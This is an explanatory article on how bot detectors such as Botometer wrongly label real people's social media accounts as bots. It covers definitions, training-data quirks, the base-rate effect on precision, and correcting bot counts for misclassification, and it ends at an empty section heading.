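# False alarms about bots: how real people come to be labelled inauthentic, and what it costs

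## What does it mean to call an account a bot?

A bot is a social media account that posts or interacts with other users wholly or partly through software. Platforms, researchers, journalists, governments and ordinary users all try to spot bots, because some operators use them to send spam, inflate the popularity of a cause or make one person's opinion look like a crowd's. Sometimes they mistake a real person's account for a bot. X (Twitter until 2023) acknowledges on its help page about suspensions that it sometimes suspends real people's accounts by mistake. In mid-March 2026 a large wave of suspensions hit the platform, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed a spam filter that had wrongly tagged some legitimate accounts, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026). The opposite mistake also happens, when an account run by software, or by a paid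 team using an invented identity, passes for an ordinary member of the public.

Whether a given accusation is a mistake depends on what the accuser meant by it, and "bot" has meant a great many things.

### The things people call bots

Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, sorted bots into six groups. Web robots, or crawlers, fetch pages in bulk for search engines and similar services. Chatbots hold a conversation with a user; the earliest famous one, ELIZA, was built at MIT in the 1960s and imitated a psychoanalyst. "Spambot" originally meant an infected computer that criminals could use to send junk mail, though people now also use the word for fake profiles that push advertisements. The remaining groups are social bots, sockpuppets and trolls, and "cyborgs", which mix software and human control.

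These meanings are easily confused. Security and hosting companies have estimated that bots generate more than half of all web traffic, and people writing about social media often open with that figure. But Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that most of these bots are crawlers and similar programs, which never communicate with anyone on a social platform.

Three terms matter most for accounts on social media. A **social bot** is a bot that operates on social media, often while passing as a person. A **troll** is a person, paid or unpaid, who posts to provoke or manipulate. A **sockpuppet** is an account that a person runs under a false identity. The staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid people near St Petersburg to post under made-up profiles, were therefore trolls operating sockpuppets, not bots. The programmer and bot-maker Darius Kazemi makes this point in *The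 bot scare* (2019), and adds that the agency had 400 to 500 employees in 2015. Much of the press nevertheless called them "Russian bots". Gorwa and Guilbeault note that Polish speakers generally treat "troll" and "bot" as interchangeable. Academics have also misused the word "bot". In one online experiment from 2017, the "bots" were accounts that the experimenter operated by hand.

### Four claims in one word

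Someone who calls an account a bot may be making any of four claims:

- software runs the account;
- its identity is false;
- it acts in concert with other accounts;
- it works for a sponsor who stays hidden.

Suppose a retired nurse supports a political party and, under the name "Daisy Fields", reposts its messages by hand eighty times a day. That is one repost every twelve minutes over sixteen waking hours, which a person with a phone and few appointments can manage, even though the total sounds automated. Calling the account automated would be false. The claim would become true if she installed an app that reposted whatever the party published, even if nothing else about her changed.

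Daisy Fields's identity is hidden but not false. X's policy on fake activity, *Authenticity* (2025), makes roughly this distinction. Users may keep pseudonymous accounts and need not display their real identity, but they may not deceive people with "manufactured identities", such as by using a stolen photograph or a misleading biography. If her profile showed a stock picture of a young man and described a serving soldier, the identity would be false even though a person still operated the account by hand.

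Now suppose that she and forty other supporters agree in a group chat each evening which posts to push. They are acting in concert, and to a stranger the sudden burst of identical reposts may look sinister. X's policy allows people to coordinate "authentically" for or against a cause, while it forbids one operator to run several accounts that push the same material. Facebook's term for the forbidden kind is coordinated inauthentic behaviour: accounts working together while misleading others about who they are. (The company explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that it judges the behaviour, not the people behind it or their message.)

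She might take undisclosed payments from the party for each repost while working alone, by hand and under her own name. Or she might have no sponsor and do everything else on the list out of enthusiasm, using an app, a fake soldier's profile and a dozen spare accounts.

The four claims vary independently, so they can combine in sixteen ways, and a reader who sees only the word "bot" cannot tell which combination the speaker means. People also tend to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the others. Posting eighty times a day, for example, is weak evidence of automation and almost no evidence about who pays.

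Real announcements combine these claims. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy, and called them "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". "Bot" implies that the accounts are automated, "farm" that they share an operator, and "inauthentic" that their identities are false, while "Chinese" gives an origin that most readers will assume is also the sponsor. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that the company gave no further detail about the operators, their ties to China, or what the rest of the accounts were doing. X may be right about all of this, since it has data that outsiders lack, and OpenAI had reported a similar cluster of likely Chinese accounts in June. But outsiders could not check the four claims separately or tell how sure the company was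 of each.

### Why the definitions differ

Researchers mostly define bots by automation because it is a matter of fact. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, count any social media account that is "totally or partially automated", and they recommend objective criteria like this one over subjective ones. Assenmacher et al. (2020), in *Demystifying Social Bots*, also include semi-automated accounts, but specify that social bots exist to communicate and to imitate human behaviour online. Kazemi defines a bot as a computer that tries to talk to people through technology meant for people to talk to each other, which includes an automated phone call from a political candidate. These definitions differ partly because researchers came from different fields. Computer security specialists worried about fake nodes, which they called "sybils", infiltrating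 a network, while social scientists worried about elections.

Platforms need a rule they can enforce against conduct they want to stop. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current rule for Facebook and Instagram, covers networks under common control that mislead people about the identity or origin of whoever is behind them. Automation is not part of the definition. X treats unauthorised automation, fake personas and coordination as separate breaches. Reddit puts an [App] label on accounts that use software in permitted ways. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the label shows that "you're interacting with a machine, not a person", Social Media Today reported. Reddit also plans to verify that a person is present without asking who the person is, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

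In everyday speech, "bot" often just means fake, and people also use it as an insult for those whose politics they dislike. So when a researcher finds that some share of the accounts in a debate are bots, meaning partly automated, newspaper readers can end up believing that the same share of the debate was fake, even if nobody lied.

### Partly automated people

Accounts that mix human and automated activity are the hardest to classify. An early and widely used definition of a cyborg, by Chu and colleagues in 2010, is a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", but Gorwa and Guilbeault observe that nobody has settled how much assistance it takes. It is unclear whether the term covers a person who schedules posts with TweetDeck, a common tool for managing accounts, or the BBC, whose accounts may post headlines automatically with an editor checking occasionally. During the 2017 British election,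 some voters volunteered their own real profiles for automated campaigning.

Assenmacher et al. searched online markets and public code repositories for bot software and found that the vast majority of it automated parts of an account, such as liking or sharing, while "intelligent" bots able to run themselves were hard to find. That finding is now dated. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that were automating their replies with chatbots, Search Engine Journal reported. Tools that automate only part of an account are still in use, though, and many people who use them don't think of themselves as bots.

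A good deal of automation is also welcome. X's *About automated account labels* gives as examples accounts that help people find vaccine appointments or send early warnings of disasters. The label links each such account to the human-run account responsible for it. X's *Automation rules* (April 2026 version) allow automatic reposts for entertainment, information or novelty, but forbid "bulk, aggressive, or spammy" reposting. AI-written replies need X's prior approval, and X's *Developer Agreement* bars even approved accounts from impersonating humans. The *Automation rules* give no number for "bulk", so it is unclear whether the nurse's reposting app would break them.

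Staff statements can add to the confusion. PiunikaWeb reported that in February 2026 Bier warned X might suspend accounts that operate without a human tapping on the screen. Taken literally, that includes the accounts that post disaster warnings. A more generous reading is that Bier meant software that bypasses X's official interface, which the written rules also prohibit.

Definitions like these determine what counts as an error. In a critical study of the bot detector Botometer, Gallwitz and Kreil labelled as human both the accounts that automatically post headlines for news agencies and the accounts that cross-post through apps. Cresci and colleagues object that a detector built to find any automation is right to flag such accounts, and that labelling them human turns correct calls into false alarms. Two of the objectors, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped to build Botometer, so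 they have a stake in the dispute, but their reasoning is sound. However, if people who read the detector's output take "bot" to mean that no person is behind the account, a flag on a news agency misleads them, whatever the builders intended. Cresci and colleagues would rather have scores for degrees of automation than a yes or no. This would help with the nurse and her app, provided that whoever passes the score on does not report it simply as "bot".

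### Right and wrong verdicts

Any procedure that sorts accounts into bots and people is a test with four possible outcomes, whether a program runs it or a moderator judges at a glance.

| | The test flags the account | The test does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **The account is a bot** | True positive | False negative (a missed bot) |
| **The account is a real person's** | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

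Three figures summarise how often each kind of mistake occurs. The *false positive rate* is the share of real people whom the test wrongly flags. *Recall* is the share of actual bots that it catches. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. Say a test examines 100 bots and 100 people, and flags 80 of the bots and 10 of the people. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. Of the 90 accounts it flagged, 80 are bots, so its precision is about 89%.

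People often confuse these figures. For someone who has just heard that a tool flagged her neighbour, precision is the one that matters. It is much lower when bots are rare among the accounts tested, even if the test's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

Filling in such a table requires *ground truth*, independent knowledge of what each account really is, which is scarce. Gorwa and Guilbeault stress that even advanced detection methods learn from bots identified by human coders, who are not especially good at the task, and that a researcher can never be fully certain. The right box also depends on which of the four claims is being tested. Flagging the nurse as automated when she reposts by hand is a false positive. Flagging her as part of a coordinated group is correct if she belongs to the evening chat, but it doesn't show deception. An Internet Research Agency employee flagged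 as software is a false positive for automation and a true positive for false identity. Showing that a real person ran the account therefore rebuts the claim of automation but not the claim of false identity.

### Who makes the judgement

Detection software gives an account a score or a label, and somebody then decides what to do with it. Academic researchers usually work from public data, so they do not see IP addresses (which roughly indicate where a device is), sign-in emails or browser fingerprints. At the time of Gorwa and Guilbeault's survey, nearly all of their studies concerned Twitter, because Facebook's public interface provided too little data.

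Platforms hold that private data and still make mistakes, as the suspensions of March 2026 showed. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) describes X's newer approach, a "liveness check" that the company may demand of accounts with "unusual or automated-looking activity". The nurse and a paid troll should both pass, since the check tests only whether a person is present and none of the other three claims.

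Officials tend to rely on other people's judgments about which accounts are fake. Kazemi describes how Willamette Week, a newspaper in Portland, Oregon, ran a third-party tool on the Twitter followers of local politicians and reported that 63% of the governor's were fake. Portland's mayor, Ted Wheeler, cited the article in a letter asking the US Department of Justice to investigate foreign interference. Kazemi calls the tool wildly inaccurate and notes that it also rated 42% of the newspaper's own followers as fake. Even an accurate count would have been weak evidence of interference, because sellers of fake followers have their accounts follow popular politicians just to look normal.

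Other users also call accounts bots, either by reporting them to the platform or by saying so in the replies. They judge from a profile and a few posts, and often from less. Kazemi found that "This guy's a bot" was a standard reply to popular political posts, including posts by people who had given television interviews.

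## How does a bot detector reach its verdict?

From 2014, anyone with a Twitter account could check a suspicious profile on a free website run by researchers at Indiana University. The tool, first called BotOrNot and later renamed Botometer, became the usual choice of social scientists. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) counted 918 Google Scholar results for the two names. Botometer's makers have published descriptions of each version, so we can trace how it assesses an account from start to finish. Most detectors that learn from labelled examples work in much the same way.

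### From a name to a score

The program first fetched the account's profile, its recent posts, and recent posts by others that mentioned it from Twitter. Version 4, released in 2020, needed the latest 200 posts. Those cover two and a half days of activity for Daisy Fields, the retired nurse who reposts her party's messages by hand eighty times a day, and nearly two years for someone who posts twice a week.

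The program then turned this material into more than a thousand numbers, called features. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, sorted them into six classes:

- profile: language, location, date of creation;
- friends: how many followers and posts the account's contacts have;
- network: who reposts and mentions whom, and which hashtags appear together;
- timing: the posting rate and the gaps between posts;
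- content: mainly counts of parts of speech;
- sentiment: how happy or excited the words are, and which emoticons appear.

Daisy's timing features would be unusual for a person. Her content features would mostly describe text written by her party's press office, since she writes almost nothing herself.

The features went into a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes/no questions ("More than fifty posts a day?", "Fewer than ten followers?") that ends in "bot" or "human". Each tree is trained on a different random selection of the training data, so their answers differ. The score is the share of trees that end in "bot", so if 62 out of 100 do, the score is 0.62. The 2016 version had seven forests, one for each class of features and one for all the features combined.

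Davis and colleagues trained BotOrNot on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 people and measured an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They warned that the tool would probably do worse on current accounts because its training data were old.

### What the number means

A Botometer score is the share of the model's decision trees that classify an account as a bot. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), a chapter by Botometer's makers, explains that the score ranks accounts by how bot-like they are but is not a probability. Many users wrongly read a score of 0.62 as a 62% chance that the account was a bot.

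The makers responded by showing scores on a scale from 0 to 5, which looks less like a percentage. Version 3 also began to calibrate the scores, using a fitted curve that converts the share of trees into the proportion of bots among training accounts with similar scores. The result is a real probability only for a population with the same mix of bots and people as the training data, which contained a far higher share of bots than Twitter did.

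So version 3 added a third figure, the "complete automation probability" or CAP. It applies Bayes' theorem to the score $S$:

$$P(\text{bot}\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid \text{bot})\,P(\text{bot})}{P(S\mid \text{bot})\,P(\text{bot})+P(S\mid \text{human})\,(1-P(\text{bot}))}$$

The makers used the training data to estimate how often bots and people get each score, and they set $P(\text{bot})$, the share of Twitter accounts that are bots, at 15%. Suppose Daisy gets a score that is four times as common among bots as among people. Her CAP is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.85), or about 41%. The 15% is the top of the 9% to 15% range that members of the same team estimated in their 2017 paper on the tool's second version. At 9%, Daisy's CAP would be 28%.

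Version 4 changed the definition of CAP to the probability that an account with the given score *or higher* is automated, according to Indiana University's *Botometer V4* (2020). Because that group includes accounts with more bot-like scores, the new figure will normally exceed the probability for the account the user looked up.

The score also comes in two versions. The English score uses all the features, including linguistic ones that only make sense for English text, and the universal score leaves those out. The website estimated an account's main language and used the appropriate score, but researchers who downloaded scores in bulk received both, with a CAP for each, and had to choose. If they used the English score for German accounts, they could not tell from the number alone that it was the wrong score.

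Version 4 also replaced the single overall forest with several specialised ones. One separates out people, and each of the others recognises one kind of bot: spammers, purchased fake followers, accounts that push stocks, self-declared bots, political "astroturf" accounts, and other bots. The most confident forest determines the result. If the human forest gives Daisy a bot score of 0.3, that counts as 0.7 in favour of "human". If the astroturf forest gives her 0.75, her final score comes from the 0.75, however low the others are. Yang and colleagues report that this design copes better with unfamiliar accounts, but it also means that an account can get a high bot score by resembling only one kind of bot. The astroturf examples included hand-labelled political bots and accounts that joined "follow trains" (mutual following to gain followers) and systematically deleted posts, both of which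 a keen partisan can do without any software.

### From a score to a verdict

Botometer scored accounts but did not classify them as bots. Its website warned users against picking an arbitrary score and treating every account above it as a bot, but many researchers did so because they needed a yes or no.

Researchers have chosen very different thresholds, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser show. The Pew Research Center used 0.43 in a 2018 study, which found that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Keller and Klinger used 0.76 when they estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German party accounts were social bots. An account with a score of 0.6 would count as a bot in the first study and a person in the second. Zhang and colleagues used 0.25 on the CAP (complete automation probability) scale. Taken literally, that score means an account is three times as likely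 to be a person as a bot.

The same threshold can also mean different things in different studies. *Brexit and bots*, a study of Twitter during a British election, used 0.43 too, but applied it to the CAP and exempted verified accounts. It chose the threshold so that the top 7% of users would count as bots. This is a defensible way to compare the most bot-like accounts with everyone else, and the group's behaviour looked the same at the other thresholds tested. But it can't measure how many bots took part, because the 7% share was chosen in advance.

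Users of other tools also have to choose a threshold. *Gender dynamics on Twitter during the 2020 U.S. Democratic presidential primary* used BotHunter, another random forest, and tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8, the range BotHunter's developers had found to balance precision against recall. A threshold below that range catches more bots but also labels more real users as bots.

Yang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid thresholds where they can and instead compare the full distribution of scores in two groups. They advise those who need a yes-or-no label to repeat the analysis at several thresholds and check whether the finding holds. Neither approach helps someone who wants to know whether a single account, such as a neighbour's, is a bot.

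### Where the labels come from

A random forest can only learn distinctions present in its training accounts, which somebody has already sorted into bots and people. The first Botometer relied on a list that Kyumin Lee, James Caverlee and a colleague had compiled with honeypots, decoy accounts that attract spammers. Later versions added fake followers bought from vendors, bots whose owners openly list them as bots, celebrities (as examples of people), and accounts that Botometer's users had reported as misclassified. For eight of the sixteen datasets used in at least one version, human annotators looked at each account and decided whether it was a bot.

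Stefano Cresci's *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) describes an experiment in which hundreds of tech-savvy social media users recognised older spambots 91% of the time and newer ones only 24% of the time. Annotators tend to agree with one another, but they may share the same wrong idea of what a bot looks like. Some dataset builders also throw out accounts on which annotators disagree, so someone like Daisy, whom one annotator might call a bot and another a devoted party member, could easily be left out of both the training data and the test data.

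### A detector with one question

How a dataset was collected can matter even more than its labels. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues tested this in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), using eleven standard datasets on which the best published detectors often scored nearly perfectly. They trained single decision trees on them, with at most four questions in a row. Rules this simple should do badly if bots are hard to tell from people.

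Simple tests did very well on three bot-detection datasets because of how the accounts had been collected or labelled. On a widely used 2017 dataset, checking whether an account had ever posted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy. The accounts that had were people, because the dataset's genuine users came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted that word. On TwiBot-20, a popular dataset from 2020, checking whether Twitter had verified the account also worked well, because verified accounts were automatically labelled human, while paid annotators labelled the rest. On a 2011 dataset, the creation date helped a great deal, since spam accounts rarely survived long enough to be old when the data were collected.

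Hays and colleagues then trained random forests on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out, to see whether what they had learned carried over. The last column below gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Dataset | Most questions in a row | Accuracy of the simple rule | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
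|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci 2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 0.84 |
| Caverlee 2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 0.57 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 0.55 |
| Gilani 2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 0.52 |
| RTbust 2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 0.53 |

When Hays and colleagues left out each of ten datasets in turn, seven gave balanced accuracies between 0.52 and 0.62. The other three, including Cresci 2017, gave better results, but they shared accounts with other datasets or were built using similar methods. The simple rule also fell well short on RTbust, whose makers had identified bots by the suspicious timing of their reposts. Hays and colleagues didn't have the timing data, but suspect that a simple rule using them would have caught up.

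Hays and colleagues took only the human accounts from six datasets and trained a simple decision tree to identify which dataset each account came from. Its balanced accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for guessing. The human accounts in one dataset therefore differ measurably from those in another, and a classifier that has learned to recognise one group of people may mistake others for bots.

Cresci and colleagues, four of whom had helped to build the 2017 dataset, argue that it is unfair to compare a rule fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose detector. They add that a rule using the verified badge exploits a leak, because TwiBot-20's makers used the badge to help label accounts. They also object that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts, but drew conclusions about the whole field. Finally, they argue that datasets are bound to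 have quirks, because one operator creates all the bots in a botnet, so those bots resemble each other, and because nobody can draw a random sample from bots that are hiding.

The third objection is fair. The fourth explains why bots differ between datasets, but not the earthquakes or the verified badges, which were quirks of the human accounts, and dataset makers do choose those accounts. If anything, the point about the leak supports Hays and colleagues, since a more complex classifier could exploit the same leak without anyone noticing.

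None of this measures Botometer's own error rate. The transfer tests used only four features (followers, accounts followed, posts and list memberships), although a companion test that trained on one dataset at a time and used every feature each pair of datasets shared gave similar results. But Botometer's makers had found the same weakness. When they trained a random forest on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUC often dropped sharply, sometimes below 0.5, which means the same trait can mark a bot in one dataset and a person in another. When they built a faster version, BotometerLite, the best combination of training data used only five of the eight candidate datasets.

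### Detectors that compare accounts

Botometer scores accounts one at a time, and a sophisticated bot can look ordinary on its own. From about 2012, several teams began looking for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. One method in Cresci's survey writes each account's history as a string of letters, with one letter for each type of action. It labels accounts as bots when many of them share a suspiciously long sequence. The method needs no labelled examples, so errors in training labels can't affect it. In 2018, new group-based detectors outnumbered new individual ones for the first time.

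What this detects is coordination or similarity, so it could flag Daisy and her group chat even though they do everything by hand.

Graph-based detectors use the connections between accounts. A graph neural network describes each account partly through the accounts it follows or that follow it, and then learns from labelled examples, as Botometer did. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) describes how the datasets for these detectors grew: TwiBot-20 covers 229,573 users, and TwiBot-22 has nearly a million labelled accounts. Connections are harder for a bot's operator to fake than a biography is. But they could also count against a real person whose followers include many bots, which may not be that person's fault, as with the politicians whom sellers' accounts follow.

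### After Twitter closed the door

All these tools needed Twitter's data, and Twitter had supplied much of it free through its API, the interface through which programs request data. WIRED's *Twitter's API crackdown will hit more than just bots* (2023) reported that free access would end on 13 February that year. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous October, said that charging at least $100 a month would "clean things up greatly". The change also cut off researchers who were counting bots, and Yang and colleagues write that many research projects stopped or went on hold. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to give researchers access to data, but Yang and colleagues were unsure at the time whether it would work in practice.

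Since June 2024, Botometer has returned archived scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the notes that OSoMe, the Indiana team, publishes with its software. The scores come from BotometerLite, which uses only profile information and ignores the content of posts, their sentiment and the network. BotometerLite was designed for speed and could handle about 8.6 million accounts a day, compared with 43,200 for version 4, but its makers acknowledge that it loses some accuracy. Users can still get a fresh score by supplying the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*. Otherwise, a Botometer score quoted in December 2026 is based on profile data more than three years old, and the archive has no scores for accounts opened since that data was collected.

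Researchers have kept building detectors, often on the older datasets. The paper on BotBR, a graph-based system from 2025, reports the best results so far on TwiBot-22, which predates the closure. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) targets accounts run by language models. Getting detectors to work on data unlike their training data is still a research problem, as the title of *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) suggests.

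Other researchers have used different platforms and sources of labels. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, used no detector. Reddit users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated comments, and two websites tally the replies. Sun and colleagues kept only accounts with at least ten votes, to reduce the number of people mistaken for bots, which left 3,389 accounts. They acknowledge that the method favours helpful, long-lived bots and probably undercounts covert ones, whose operators may delete the account before ten people have voted.

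## Why can a good detector be wrong about most of the accounts it flags?

The fraction of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on its error rates and on the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of bots among the accounts it checks. If bots are rare, nearly every account belongs to a real person, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are bots.

### Precision and the base rate

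Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people, and someone runs it on 1,000 accounts. If 150 of them are bots, it flags 135 of those. It also flags 5% of the 850 people, or 42.5 on average. That makes 177.5 flagged accounts, of which 135, or 76%, are bots. Here is the same sum with fewer bots:

| Bots per 1,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
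| 150 | 135 | 42.5 | 76% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The number of real people it flags hardly changes, because every row has at least 850 of them, but the number of bots it catches falls from 135 to 9.

If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

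The top is the share of all accounts that are bots and get flagged, and the bottom is the share that get flagged, whether or not they are bots. Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, which calls precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity".

This calculation is easier to do in your head with odds. The recall divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a bot than a person. Here it is 90 / 5 = 18. Multiplying the odds before the test that an account is a bot by this ratio gives the odds once it has been flagged. With 5% bots, the odds are 1 to 19 before the test and 18 to 19 after a flag, slightly worse than even. This detector is therefore wrong about most of the accounts it flags whenever bots make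 up less than about 5.3% of accounts.

Test results can hide this, because bots often make up a far larger share of test sets than of real platforms. The best classifier in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* was tested on 314 bots and 416 people. It flagged 282 of the bots and only 9 of the people, a precision of 97%. With the same error rates, its precision would be 88% if 15% of accounts were bots, 69% if 5% were and 30% if 1% were. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because it is estimated from only nine errors. The true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 4%, so if 1% of accounts were bots, the precision could be between 18% and 48%.

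These figures are averages over everyone the detector checks. Daisy Fields, who reposts eighty times a day, is more likely to set off a false alarm than someone who posts twice a week, but bots are probably also more common among accounts as active as hers. So the precision for the whole group may be too high or too low for those accounts.

### Testing Botometer on accounts that nobody could dispute

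Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked whether Botometer had this problem. Every midnight from 3 March to 2 June 2019, they fetched its version 3 scores for 4,134 accounts, about 375,000 scores in total. They chose mostly accounts that a person would easily classify: 516 members of the German parliament; 502 members of the US Congress; 928 openly automated accounts, mostly from a catalogue of creative bots; and 27 German-language bots. They added 2,161 accounts that Botometer's makers had themselves labelled and used to train it.

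Botometer's AUC, the chance that it scores a random bot above a random person, was 0.85 over the whole collection, compared with 0.94 in its makers' 2017 paper. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Recall depends only on the bots and the false positive rate only on the people, so the curve is the same whether bots are half of the accounts or one in a hundred. That makes AUC useful for comparing detectors, but precision can't be calculated from AUC alone.

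So Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also measured the area under a second curve, which plots precision against recall. This area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and a detector that guessed at random would score about the base rate. To imitate Twitter's population, they then drew 100,000 accounts at random from their data, with replacement, so that 15% were bots, a figure they took from the 2017 paper.

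| Accounts | AUC | Precision–recall area, original mix | Precision–recall area, 15% bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| US politicians and bots | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Accounts labelled by Botometer's makers | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| German politicians and bots | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| German politicians and German bots | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Changing the share of bots to 15% barely affected the AUC. The area under the precision–recall curve fell in every row except the last, where it rose because only 27 of the original 543 accounts (5%) were bots, so the change made bots more common.

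They then applied the threshold of 0.76 that Keller and Klinger had used on the followers of German parties. In the full collection, 41% of the accounts that scored above it belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. In the set of German politicians and bots, 76% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 90% of the bots.

The false positive rate behind the 41% is low, at about 2.5%. The sample had 15,000 bots, and a recall of 20% means that Botometer flagged 3,000 of them. If those 3,000 were 59% of the flagged accounts, it flagged about 5,085 accounts in all, including about 2,085 of the 85,000 people in the sample. The same calculation for the German set gives 5.6%, close to the 5.2% in the raw data, where 27 of the 516 German politicians scored above the threshold.

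Botometer wrongly flagged 2.5% of people, half the rate of the imaginary detector above, but with 15% bots its precision was lower, at 59% against 76%. Its high threshold also let most of the bots through, so the likelihood ratio was only about 8. For the German set the ratio was less than 2, so a flag was barely evidence that an account was a bot. Precision falls further when bots are rarer. With 9% bots, the bottom of the range in the 2017 paper, about 55% of the accounts flagged in the full collection would have belonged to people.

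Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 by hand and found that one was, because its owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter too. Most of the others had been largely inactive. So partial automation explains at most one of the 27 errors, even if partly automated accounts count as bots.

The scores also varied from day to day. Over the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians, 0.6% of the US politicians and 27.2% of the openly automated bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on at least one other. Researchers who collected scores on different days could therefore count different sets of accounts as bots, and checking the same person every day gives more chances of a false alarm than checking once.

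The 41% is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole, because neither members of parliament nor bots that announce themselves are typical accounts. Covert bots would probably be harder to catch, which would lower the precision further. But the study tested version 3, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that version 4 performs better overall. They recommend that researchers who want to publish a number of bots check every flagged account by hand, or at least a random sample if there are too many, and repeat the scoring over time. They reject the advice of Yang and colleagues to compare distributions of scores instead of using a threshold, because their own sets of accounts had differently shaped distributions even when the share of bots was identical.

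### Counting flagged accounts

Many studies report the share of accounts above a threshold as the share of bots, but the two can differ. When 15% of accounts are bots, the imaginary detector flags 17.75%, which is close. When 1% are bots, it flags 5.85%, nearly six times the true share, and when there are none, it still flags 5%. The two shares match exactly only when a third of the accounts are bots, because then there are as many false alarms as missed bots.

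A detector's bot count can also be too low. Botometer flagged about 5.1% of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's resampled accounts, though 15% were bots. Publishing that figure would have understated the number of bots threefold while counting about 2,000 real people as bots.

Researchers can correct the total if they know the error rates. The flagged share $q$ is made up of the bots the detector catches and the people it wrongly flags:

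$$q=r\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, derived for medical screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Machine-learning researchers call it the "adjusted count", and *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that checks language models for authoritarian leanings, uses it to correct for an imperfect automatic judge. For the imaginary detector, a flagged share of 5.85% becomes (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 1%. For Botometer, with a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 2.45%, the flagged share of 5.085% becomes (5.085 − 2.45) / (20 − 2.45) = 15%. The Botometer result only confirms the arithmetic, since the error rates and the flagged share came from the same sample. The correction adjusts only the overall share of bots and can't show which flagged accounts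 belong to people.

Error rates are hard to get in practice. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the method needs unbiased error rates for the application at hand, and a bot detector's error rates vary a great deal. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil report that, with the midpoint of the scale as the cutoff, Botometer's false positive rate for members of the US Congress was 47% in April 2018 and 0.4% in May 2019.

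Keller and Klinger estimated that 9.9% of the German parties' followers were bots. If Botometer had the error rates that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found in their German set, the corrected figure would be about 98%, which is absurd. If it had wrongly flagged 9.9% of real followers, the corrected figure would be zero. The correction is this unstable because it divides by the difference between the recall (10%) and the false positive rate (5.6%), which is small. If the two rates were equal, the formula would divide by zero, and the flagged share would be the same however many bots there were.

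One remedy is to treat the false positive rate as a range. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of faults in vibrating machinery, used 5% to 10% for recordings that were easy to judge and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard cases. It set its estimate to zero wherever the flagged share fell below the false positive rate.

Collecting more accounts does not help much. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) used software to classify 17.7 million tweets. Its margin of error was about 2.5 percentage points either way after allowing for the software's mistakes, but would have been about 0.02 points if the software had made none.

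### Musk against Twitter

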